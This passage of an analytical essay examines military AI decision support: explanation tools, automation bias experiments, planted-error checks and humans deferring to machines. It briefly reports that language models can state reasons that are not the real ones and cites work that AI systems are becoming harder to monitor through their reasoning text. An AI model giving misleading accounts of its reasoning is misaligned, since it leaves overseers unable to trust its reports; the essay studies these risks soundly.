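Language models can also give a reason that is not the real one. Suppose a model recommends a northern route and writes that the southern bridge may flood, but the deciding factor was that the commander's draft order mentioned the north first. The staff can test the stated reason by deleting the flood warning from the briefing and asking again. If the model now recommends the south, the warning mattered. If it still recommends the north, the warning may have been irrelevant, or the briefing may also mention a minefield in the south that was enough to rule out that route. Saving everything the model wrote would not reveal the real reason, because the record would contain only the stated one.

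People also give unreliable accounts of their reasons. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon study centre in Hawaii, argues that fear, imperfect memory and time pressure have always made decisions in war opaque. Software can record what information it used and which options it rejected. Such a log would probably be more reliable than an officer's memory months later, and it would help an investigator establish what the commander knew. But if the log showed only that the software scored a plan at 0.62 and dropped it, the investigator could not tell from that whether the score was sensible.

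### What explanation tools show

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran an explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021 that aimed to make models easier to understand without much loss of accuracy, and to help users judge when to trust them. Since then, according to Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox*, defence policy has moved from explainability towards performance, sound data and process audits. Many tools for explaining a model's output are still available, but each can mislead a commander in a different way.

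A heat map highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced a label. Wood describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software analysed a photograph of a dog and the heat map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". A heat map shows where the evidence was but not how the network interpreted it. A bright patch over the truck's cylinder would look just as convincing for a fuel tanker as for a launcher.

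Another tool displays the past cases that the model treats as most similar. An analyst can compare the truck with five earlier pictures and may notice that they share the same kind of road and evening light. But if the archive holds 5,000 launchers and only 50 tankers photographed from this angle, the five closest matches may well all be launchers even when the truck is a tanker. Comparing similar cases also does little to expose decoys, since a good decoy is built to resemble the real thing.

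A confidence score is useful if it is calibrated, which means that about 90 of every 100 labels marked "90 per cent" turn out to be right. A unit can check this by counting the correct labels, provided it later learns what the objects were. A model calibrated in the desert may still display "90 per cent" in snow, even if only 60 in 100 of those labels are right.

The score also depends on which categories the model has. Many networks give each category a raw score and then compare the scores to produce percentages. With only two categories, launcher and tanker, the usual formula is

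confidence in "launcher" = 1 / (1 + e^(T − L))

where L and T are the raw scores for launcher and tanker. A clear picture of a launcher might score 12 for launcher and 9 for tanker, which gives a confidence of 95 per cent. A mobile crane, which is neither, might score −6 and −9. The difference is 3 in both cases, so the screen again shows "launcher, 95 per cent". The low raw scores might have warned the analyst that the vehicle was something else, but the percentage leaves them out.

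Written reasons are the easiest explanations to read but perhaps the hardest to check. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, compare them to a parent's story about Santa Claus, a satisfying explanation for the presents that has nothing to do with how they got there. Some language models write out their working before they answer, which can help a reviewer. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that AI systems are losing several of the properties that make monitoring possible. The institute wants to catch misbehaving AI agents partly by reading their reasoning text, and a staff officer who reviews a model's plan relies on the same kind of text. The farmhouse may have affected the plan even if the written working never mentions it.

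Wood argues that a short explanation may leave out the factor that caused a system's mistake, while one long enough to include it may take more time and technical training to understand than a soldier has. He therefore thinks explanations are mainly useful to engineers, before a system goes into service or after it fails. He also worries that armies will treat explainability as a formality, and hand a system to people who barely know it because it appears to explain its outputs.

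### Whether explanations improve decisions

The evidence that explanations lead to better decisions is weak. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's review of 106 experiments found no significant effect on team performance when the AI explained its answers or displayed its confidence. Those experiments are too old to cover current language models, which can answer follow-up questions. The Air Force's published DASH results do not compare the same software with and without explanations.

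Even a trial in which explanations raised accuracy could mislead. Suppose the machine from the previous section that is right 95 per cent of the time has a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of its errors and wrongly overrules 5 per cent of its correct labels. Now suppose a fluent explanation accompanies every label and persuades the reviewer to drop half of their objections, whether the label is right or wrong.

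| Per 1,000 labels | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors caught | 20 | 10 |
| Machine errors missed | 30 | 40 |
| Correct labels wrongly overruled | 47.5 | 23.75 |
| Team accuracy | 92.3% | 93.6% |

The team's accuracy rises because the reviewer vetoes fewer labels from a machine that is usually right, although the explanations have not helped the reviewer tell right labels from wrong ones. But if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong veto, total harm rises by about a fifth. A good trial would therefore count errors caught and wrong vetoes separately, and include some cases where the machine is wrong but its explanation sounds convincing.

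Ordinary product testing can have the same effect as those explanations. Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, describes a hypothetical targeting system that is better than people at recognising legitimate targets. Test staff keep distrusting it when something near the target looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove the distracting information from the screen, the staff accept more of the correct labels, and the scores improve. Davidovic asks how much control operators have once developers have adjusted the display until they accept the system's labels. The change also removes information that might make an operator hesitate when the bus is real.

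Questioning a machine also takes time. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated Taiwan crisis, in which leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations and slowed down to examine the system's logic. The delay would be worthwhile if it exposed bad advice, but it is wasted if the headquarters gets only plausible stories in reply.

### Must a commander know the machine's reasons?

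The main argument against relying on opaque systems has three premises:

1. A commander who orders an attack must have reasons for it and be able to state them.
2. An opaque system gives no reasons for its recommendations.
3. A commander who follows a recommendation without knowing the reasons behind it has no adequate reasons for the order.

If all three are true, responsible commanders may not rely on opaque systems. Maoz (2026) takes a similar view in *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra basata…*, an essay published in the Italian edition of MIT Technology Review in April. The essay calls it an illusion that humans can intervene in an AI-based war, because we do not fully understand how AI works inside. The strike on the school seems a poor fit for the scenario Maoz warned about, although *Measure what the machine does* treats it as close to that scenario.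 The known fault was out-of-date information, and a person could have found it by checking a recent picture, without understanding any software.

The demand that commanders have reasons is sound, but a commander's reasons can differ from the machine's. A commander might attack the launcher because it threatens an airfield. The software contributes only the factual claim that the truck is a launcher, and the commander can have good evidence for that claim without knowing how the network works. But when software ranks plans, the ranking can contain a moral judgement, such as giving little weight to the danger to the farmhouse. The commander cannot properly answer for that judgement without knowing about it, so the argument from reasons applies more strongly to plans than to labels.

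Staff usually cannot get reasons for a large network's judgement in a single case, but they can often learn which inputs it used, how its answer changes when they alter one, and where it has failed before. Sometimes the missing reasons matter little. Wood gives the example of AI pilots in simulated dogfights. Their choices are almost certainly opaque, but they are unlikely to hit the wrong kind of target in a fight between jets.

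The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because people often rely on things they can't follow. A pilot trusts an altimeter without knowing how to build one, and a commander accepts a surgeon's word that a soldier is unfit to fight. In both cases, a record of being right takes the place of an explanation. Commanders also rely on tests by other people. According to the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black*, they have traditionally been able to trust that the weapons issued to them are lawful, because states should not acquire any that aren't. The article predicts that states will treat the trustworthiness of AI as a matter of degree, with the required level depending on what the system does and what happens if it goes wrong.

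Wood compares an opaque system to a combat dog. A handler can't look inside the dog's mind, but after long training together knows when it will behave and when it probably won't. An animal psychologist who can explain dogs in general may be worse at predicting this one. Wood says he can recognise six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, including one for food that might be nearby and another for food that definitely is. He doubts a written guide would enable a stranger to do the same.

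Wood's other example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after the crew mistook it for a fighter. Engineers could have explained the ship's combat system, and Wood blames overconfidence, a poor interface and failures of teamwork. The case shows that an explainable system can still be part of a disaster, though not that explanations are useless.

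The comparison with dogs is helpful, but a handler can watch a dog change slowly, whereas a software update can change a system overnight without changing its interface. After the Pentagon replaced the language model in Maven in 2026, what users had learned about how the old model behaved may no longer have applied.

### When a track record runs out

A track record is weak evidence of reliability if it rests on only a few tests. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 300 perfect tests, the rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 perfect tests. A planning tool that has succeeded in all 20 of its exercises could still fail about one time in seven.

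These figures apply only if the tests resemble the war. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies writing for CSIS, argues that AI predictions tend to get worse where data are sparse or manipulated by an enemy. Nuclear war is the extreme case, because a system would have to learn from simulations of how adversaries might behave. An enemy can also change the conditions, so 3,000 successful tests against last year's decoys may be little evidence of how a system will handle one built last week.

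Human experts have the same difficulty. Few generals have fought enough campaigns for anyone to estimate their failure rate, and an unfamiliar deception can fool them too. But a stated reason helps people notice when a judgement no longer applies. If an officer recommends a ford because the river is low, anyone who sees heavy rain knows to ask again. Staff can't learn that rain matters from software that recommends the ford without giving a reason, even if it has been right 95 per cent of the time. The stated reason has to be the real one, however, or the staff will watch the river and miss the actual cause of the plan's failure.

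Track records are therefore most convincing for tasks that recur often, give quick feedback and change little. Intercepting mortar rounds comes close to meeting these conditions, as does recognising vehicles when analysts later learn what the vehicles were. Deciding where to commit the reserve in a new war does not, and a commander needs reasons much more for that decision.

### Control by limits set in advance

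In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2026), Wood goes further, arguing that people can keep meaningful control of a weapon that selects and attacks targets unsupervised, even if some of its parts are opaque, as long as they set tight enough limits before release. Similarly, a soldier who throws a grenade controls it without controlling the path of every fragment, and the soldier's responsibility lies in deciding whether to use a grenade there at all.

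Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, release it at night when civilian machines are unlikely to be out, and require several sensors to agree before it attacks. They can also give it a short range or have it switch itself off after an hour. He argues that with enough such limits, the weapon carries out what its user intended.

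A simple calculation shows why this can work without an explanation of the software:

expected wrong attacks = civilian machines present × chance of attacking each one

Limits on where and when a weapon can operate reduce the harm even from a fault that nobody has found. If 20 bulldozers and tractors are in the area by day and the weapon has a 5 per cent chance of attacking each one, the expected number of wrong attacks is one. At night, with only one machine out, it is 0.05. If the testers were badly wrong and the true chance is 50 per cent, the daytime figure rises to 10, but the night figure rises only to 0.5.

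The defence is weaker when users don't know what to keep the weapon away from. Wood's users avoid bulldozers because they know the weapon mistakes them for tanks. An opaque network might also mistake grain lorries under tarpaulins for tanks, and nobody would think to avoid those until after an accident. Wood assumes that armies act in good faith and understand their systems well, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

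Davidovic also doubts that a person must approve each target. She sees no significant moral difference between picking one target and defining a group of targets when the evidence is equally good. She gives more weight to how many people a system wrongly harms than to how close the operator is to the final decision. If a human check reduces that number, the army should keep it.

Wood is more worried about software that only gives advice. He calls a system "will-extending" if it carries out a decision a person has already made, and "will-offloading" if it leads the person to hand the decision over. His typical example of will-offloading is a decision-support system, which supplies an answer before the user has formed one. Automation bias then makes that answer hard to set aside. By this standard, an unsupervised weapon in an empty valley can be under better control than a planning assistant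 that cannot fire anything. Wood accepts that good design and training can prevent offloading, and he cites another philosopher who defends deferring to highly reliable tools.

A headquarters could limit the software's advice as well, for instance by letting it pair weapons only with targets that people have already approved, or propose routes only within fixed boundaries. Such limits suit narrow questions but are less useful when a commander wants the software to suggest something that nobody at the headquarters has thought of.

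### The brilliant plan that makes no sense

Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to put commanders in the position of William Tecumseh Sherman in 1863, during the American Civil War. Ulysses S. Grant proposed to capture Vicksburg by marching deep into enemy territory and cutting his army loose from its supply lines. Sherman, one of his best generals, predicted defeat but obeyed, and the city fell. Hill and Blair also point to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought its 37th move in one game was a mistake, but the move helped it win.

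A commander who accepts only plans that make sense will reject the machine's most original ideas, perhaps while an enemy uses similar ones, but one who also accepts plans that seem absurd will approve some that really are. Hill and Blair argue that the problem will grow, because the more creative a machine's strategy is, the harder it will be to understand at the time.

People remember Vicksburg and AlphaGo because the strange idea worked, so these cases are not evidence of how often strange ideas work. Suppose 10 of every 100 baffling plans are brilliant and the other 90 are flawed. Accepting them all makes sense only if a success gains more than nine times as much as a failure loses. An army that loses its supply lines may not get another chance, whereas a Go program can lose thousands of practice games with almost no harm.

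Hill and Blair suggest checking plans against each other instead of explaining them. Several independently built AI systems could work on the same problem, much as artillery units calculate firing data separately and fire only when the results agree. The commander would receive a recommendation if the systems agreed, and people would investigate if they disagreed.

In the example, suppose a second system approves 90 per cent of the brilliant plans and 20 per cent of the flawed ones. Of the 100 plans, 9 brilliant and 18 flawed ones pass, so a plan that passes has a one-in-three chance of being brilliant. If a third system has the same record but its errors are independent, a plan that both approve has about a 69 per cent chance of being brilliant. But if the third system makes the same mistakes as the second, it approves the same 27 plans and the chance stays at one in three. Systems from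 different companies may well share mistakes, because their makers draw on much of the same published material.

The artillery comparison is also weak because a gun aimed at a known point has a correct setting that every good calculation should find, whereas a battle may have several good plans. If one system finds a brilliant manoeuvre and three others propose a conventional attack, a rule that requires agreement will favour the conventional attack or return the decision to a commander who does not understand the manoeuvre. Asking the other systems to find faults in the strange plan would work better.

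People can also check a plan without seeing why it is the best one. Suppose software proposes moving the reserve away from the enemy's main attack. The staff can work out whether the roads will carry the reserve, whether its fuel will last and how long it would take to return. They can ask what the enemy would have to do for the plan to succeed, and watch for signs of it. If the move is reversible, the commander can begin it before committing fully.

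These checks would let through many original plans while stopping those that fail on fuel or time. They help less when success depends mainly on how the enemy reacts, as it did at Vicksburg. Sherman could not check the enemy's reaction in advance either, but he knew Grant, could argue with him, and had seen him command in earlier battles. A commander given a baffling plan by a newly updated model has much less basis for trusting it, and has good reason to reject the plan if the army could not survive its failure.

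## Reliance: why people accept or reject a machine's advice

A commander who cannot follow a machine's reasoning still has to decide how far to rely on it, and people err by relying too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable than the person. Reliance is calibrated when trust matches the machine's actual reliability in the situation at hand, a definition *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) takes from the researchers Lee and See. The detection model in the earlier example is much less accurate in snow than in desert, so a calibrated officer accepts most of its labels in the desert and checks most of them in snow.

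Over-reliance leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following bad advice, such as bombing a fuel tanker because the software labelled it a launcher. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it, such as the real launcher hidden under trees. A shortlist of targets can also cause errors of omission. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines an AI highlighting one building on a targeting screen full of structures while the aircraft have only minutes of fuel left.

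A bad result does not prove that anyone was biased. If the machine is usually right and the person who followed it had no other information, that person may have been unlucky.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. The battery's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably also failed, so it did not answer the battery's electronic challenge.

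The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to both human and machine failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

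The Kuwait case is a standard example of automation bias, but the crew had little other evidence to check the computer's against. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they had incomplete information about friendly aircraft. The army had sent them to war with this gap, broad criteria and instructions to trust the computer, so much of the misplaced trust was the army's.

In July 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* misread accurate data from the ship's Aegis combat system. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Aegis recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. One operator also reported a military code, which probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The captain fired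 at the airliner less than four minutes after first learning of the possible threat. The American investigation concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led crew members to distort the data unconsciously.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, present the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. That goes too far, because Aegis had the right height and code but the crew made the identification, so there was no correct recommendation to reject. The consoles displayed height as a number, so an operator had to compare readings over time to see that the aircraft was climbing. A more sceptical crew might have saved the Tornado, but scepticism about the computer would not have saved the airliner, because the *Vincennes* crew needed to look at its data again.

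### The students and the gauges

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computerised aid. Much of the later research builds on this experiment. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

In one experiment, eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight flights, 100 events required them to press a button. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly or, in the second row, noticed. The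 last figure in the third row comes from subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 for which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it, and they followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the results should cause alarm about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall, because they handled about 11 more ordinary events correctly and only about six fewer of the events that the aid got wrong. Whether the aid is worth using depends on what the events are. If an event that the aid got wrong mattered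 twice as much as an ordinary one, the students without the aid would do slightly better.

The students relied on the aid more than they claimed to trust it. On average they thought it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Surveys of attitudes therefore predict behaviour poorly. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Their answers are useful but do not show whether they would catch the AI's mistakes.

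The students in Skitka's experiment were working for course credit and were in no danger. They also had gauges that were never wrong, which a Patriot crew does not have. The experiment therefore shows that people neglect good evidence, but not how well they would weigh two doubtful sources against each other.

### Aircraft silhouettes and West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn studied the question in a much larger group in 2022, about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person saw ten aircraft, each for seven or ten seconds, and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change the answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

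People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with a modest background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. However, a higher rate of switching does not necessarily mean more mistakes, because some people may have switched to a correct answer. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, with nothing at stake.

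In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so the rates when it was wrong are more useful. A statistical model estimated these at about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

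The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two. People whose trust is well calibrated should respond to such information, but in this experiment it didn't help them judge the advice, because the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often as the other.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44 or 45 per cent of rounds, which they treat as algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates the aversion, because it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Their analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, and 236 cadets would have had about 520 easier rounds with AI advice in total. If those rounds are included, a cadet who kept a correct answer would count as having rejected the advice.

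The cadets' lower rate of bad switches is encouraging, but the experiment does not show that West Point's training caused it. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent right during practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, although the statistical model adjusted for this difference. The design could not measure errors of omission, because participants received advice on every aircraft for which they could change their answer.

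### More realistic targeting tasks

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest recent experiment with military participants, tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would do heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, though more detailed information closed the gap.

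This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will accept whatever a computer proposes. It doesn't show that they judged well, because a person can approve too many strikes on human advice and still approve fewer on a machine's. Closing the gap is clearly an improvement only if the extra detail helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones. Shereshevsky calls the experiment "a single study with clear limitations". People in an experiment also know that somebody is watching them and that no real strike will follow, whereas an officer in the tenth hour of a shift may take less care.

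*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller Australian experiment in which officer cadets watched short films and decided whether to fire a simulated gun. In each film, a person carrying a weapon or a harmless object approached friendly soldiers. Some films had correct AI-style labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no significant difference to the 54 cadets who saw clear films, or to another 27 who saw darker, blurred ones.

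The cadets found an unusually shaped camera very hard to recognise. The model estimated that they made the right decision 94 per cent of the time when a person in military clothing held a rifle, even with a wrong label, but the figure fell to 32 per cent when the object was the camera. Accurate labels could have prevented many of those mistaken shots, but the cadets apparently ignored them. However, the blurred test had only 27 participants, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

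Ignoring the labels may have been reasonable, since they were wrong half the time, as was the advice in the aircraft survey. But Skitka's aid gave the right instruction about 94 per cent of the time, and people made errors by following it. This difference probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the experiments. Skitka's aid was the more realistic machine, because an army would not knowingly buy software that is wrong half the time. However, the Israeli and Australian participants were more realistic users than Skitka's students.

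### What changes reliance

Time pressure increases reliance because checking takes time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 people assessed medical images with AI advice. They moved on average 48 per cent of the way from their own estimate to the AI's without a time limit, and 54 per cent under time pressure. The increase was modest, but a laboratory deadline is a different kind of pressure from the one minute the Patriot crew had.

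Workload matters in a similar way, and an aid does not necessarily reduce it. Skitka's students found the flights equally difficult with and without the aid, and those who had it were no better at following the target. The aid had not freed enough attention to improve the rest of their work. On the *Vincennes*, the crew had to divide their attention between the gunboats and the airliner.

People also rely more on advice when they are unsure of what they see. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people distinguish enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty, with a robot advising them, and concluded that the participants trusted the robot too much. The Australian cadets, who mostly felt able to see for themselves, paid little attention to labels. Headquarters staff who see a truck only through sensors are closer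 to the situation of Holbrook's participants.

Experienced people usually rely less on a machine's advice, and *Stuck on Suggestions* found this among participants with more professional experience. This helps if their own judgement is good, but a veteran may also dismiss correct advice about an enemy who has changed tactics. Experience also does not prevent every mistake, and research on airline pilots has found that more experienced pilots can miss more of what the automation fails to flag.

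Fear of blame can lead people to accept a machine's advice or to reject it. Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer writing for the Modern War Institute, points out that a commander may reject a machine's output and suffer unexpected casualties, or accept it and find it was wrong. If an inquiry would treat the first mistake more harshly, accepting is safer for the commander's career. But people also tend to blame harmful action more than harmful inaction, which may be one reason the Israeli participants hesitated over machine-recommended strikes that would kill many civilians. An air defence crew's hesitation could kill the people they are protecting, so the same fear may make them quicker to fire when a machine recommends it.

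Making people formally accountable does not seem to be enough. In an experiment with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may just be more careful people. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that had never appeared, much as the *Vincennes* crew reported a descent that had not happened.

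Researchers have less evidence about how rank affects reliance. A junior operator may hesitate to question a label that a senior officer has already accepted, but Kahn and colleagues list non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers among the groups researchers still need to test.

### Why a better machine's errors are harder to catch

A reviewer's doubts become less reliable as the machine improves, even if the reviewer's eyesight and attention stay the same. Suppose the reviewer doubts 80 per cent of wrong labels and 10 per cent of correct ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 labels.

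| Machine's accuracy | Wrong labels that look odd | Correct labels that look odd | Chance that an odd-looking label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 95% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 99% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

With the 80 per cent machine, a reviewer who feels doubtful is usually right. With the 99 per cent machine, the reviewer is wrong about 12 times for every time they are right. After a few days of that, they learn to ignore their doubts. This is a reasonable response to experience, and it is also how the eight wrong labels get through. (It is closely related to the earlier calculation of when a reviewer does more harm than good.)

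Attention declines as well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Occasional failures remind users to check. The remaining mistakes also get harder to catch, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. Those that are left are more likely to involve good decoys or unusual vehicles, which fool people too.

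A more accurate machine is usually still worth having, even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. If a machine is 90 per cent accurate and the reviewer catches 70 per cent of its errors, 30 errors per 1,000 labels get through. If it is 99 per cent accurate and the reviewer catches only 20 per cent, eight get through. Planning on the old catch rate is dangerous, however, because an army that did so would expect three errors instead of eight.

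### Training and warnings

Telling people to be careful does little to reduce their errors. In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second crew member did not significantly reduce errors, although the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do. Displaying "Verify" beside each instruction and telling students they must check every instruction also had no significant effect.

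Training about automation bias did help. Students who learned how people over-rely on such aids still followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. The training did not reduce errors of omission, which makes sense because an unannounced event, unlike a suspicious instruction, gives people nothing to check.

Training on a particular system's known failures would probably work better than general warnings. A Patriot crew that had practised with false missile tracks might have recognised one. An analyst who knows that a model confuses tankers with launchers at dusk knows when to check its output. The training has to change when the software does, and it cannot cover failures that nobody has found yet.

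### Uncertainty, and the human's view first

A machine can help its users judge when to trust it by showing when it is unsure. The West Point cadets responded to information about an adviser's testing, so an honest figure for its reliability might have improved their decisions. But people may still follow the machine where it is weak. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's leading answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions it got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it got wrong. Adding explanations does not reliably fix this, for reasons described in the previous section.

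When the researchers instead gave people parts of each problem to solve without showing them the AI's answers, the same pattern did not appear. This supports the earlier suggestion that analysts record their own view before they see the machine's. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), which compared ways of presenting AI support, also supports it. People who saw no recommendation kept a cautious threshold for saying yes. Recommendations made people readier to say yes but did not change their overall performance. In targeting, such a shift could mean fewer missed launchers and more attacks on harmless trucks, with no change in the accuracy score.

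The aircraft surveys also asked people for their own answer before giving advice, but they had no group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the order helped. Neither of the two 2026 studies was about combat. At ten seconds per judgement, having people judge 1,000 labels before seeing the advice would take nearly three hours. A headquarters could reserve the procedure for cases where a mistake would do the most harm, such as a strike near a farmhouse.

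An analyst who independently checks the machine's labels will still miss objects that it never labelled. To look for these, the analyst could watch a random 1 per cent of the video in which the software found nothing, such as five hours out of 500. The analyst would miss most of the overlooked vehicles this way, but could estimate how many there were and tell whether the number was rising.

### Planted errors

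A more direct remedy, long used in airport security, is software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and lets supervisors see how many the screeners catch. A targeting unit could plant wrong labels in the same way. If a 99 per cent accurate machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 labels, planting 40 more raises the total to 50, which gives reviewers more reason to keep looking. The unit can also use the planted errors to estimate how many real ones reviewers catch. If they catch 30 of the 40, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 60 and 86 per cent. Planting correct labels that look suspicious would measure how often reviewers wrongly reject the machine's advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that a test of people using AI has to count both the errors they catch and the correct answers they reject.

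The planted errors have to resemble the machine's real ones. Reviewers who learn to spot crude fakes may still miss a good decoy, and the unit's high score would then mean little. The military experiments described above did not test the method, so its value for targeting is unproven. Planting false targets in a live system is also dangerous, because the software must remove each one before anyone can act on it, and a fault in that step could lead to a missile strike on a harmless object such as a tractor. Replaying recorded feeds with errors added would avoid that risk, but reviewers who know they are looking at a replay may pay closer attention than usual.

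## The minotaur: whether the machine ends up in charge

People who accept a machine's advice nearly every time may end up just carrying out its choices, which in effect puts the machine in charge. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke predicted in 2023 that many human-machine teams would become like this, and called such a team a minotaur. The minotaur of Greek myth had a bull's head on a man's body, the reverse of a centaur.

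Sparrow and Henschke rest their prediction on three premises:

1. Software is getting better at planning and choosing faster than robots are getting better at physical work.
2. As combat speeds up, forces that let machines choose will beat forces that wait for people.
3. Advice that is usually right comes to have the force of an order.

They conclude that in many teams a machine will choose the targets and set the goals, while people do the carrying, loading and repairing.

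Their main civilian example is the Amazon warehouse. Software decides which goods to send and uses handheld devices to tell workers what to collect and where to find it. It assigns goods to whatever location will save time rather than to fixed places, so the workers could not find them without it.

Their infantry example is a mixed-reality headset that the US Army based on Microsoft's HoloLens. In a 2022 notice to suppliers, the Army said it was interested in adding target detection, tactical predictions and a "digital battlefield assistant". Sparrow and Henschke doubt that the software would remain an assistant. The headset might mark a doorway as a threat because a drone can see behind the wall, while the soldier sees only a door. Ignoring the mark could get the squad killed, so the soldier would obey it even though nobody had given an order.

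They suspect that C-RAM, the base-defence gun Paul Scharre uses as his model centaur, is already a minotaur, because its operator is unlikely to override it.

### Have robots caught up?

Ground robots have spread quickly since 2023. The Ukrainian army's robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy*, 2026). In one brigade, robots do 80 per cent of the logistics, and one armed robot held a fighting position for over a month (Modern War Institute, *Networked for War*). In a July mission, an uncrewed boat put an armed robot ashore on Russian-held land, where the robot engaged targets (Bidochko, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, 2026).

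However, RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) reports that most ground robots are still remotely operated and cannot cross obstacles that infantry can climb or wade through. Their autonomy tends to be limited to narrow tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions. The software can therefore help find the enemy while a person steers around the craters, which fits the premise that physical work is harder for machines. Combat is also still rare, making up 2 per cent of ground-robot tasks in the same brigade, according to Bidochko.

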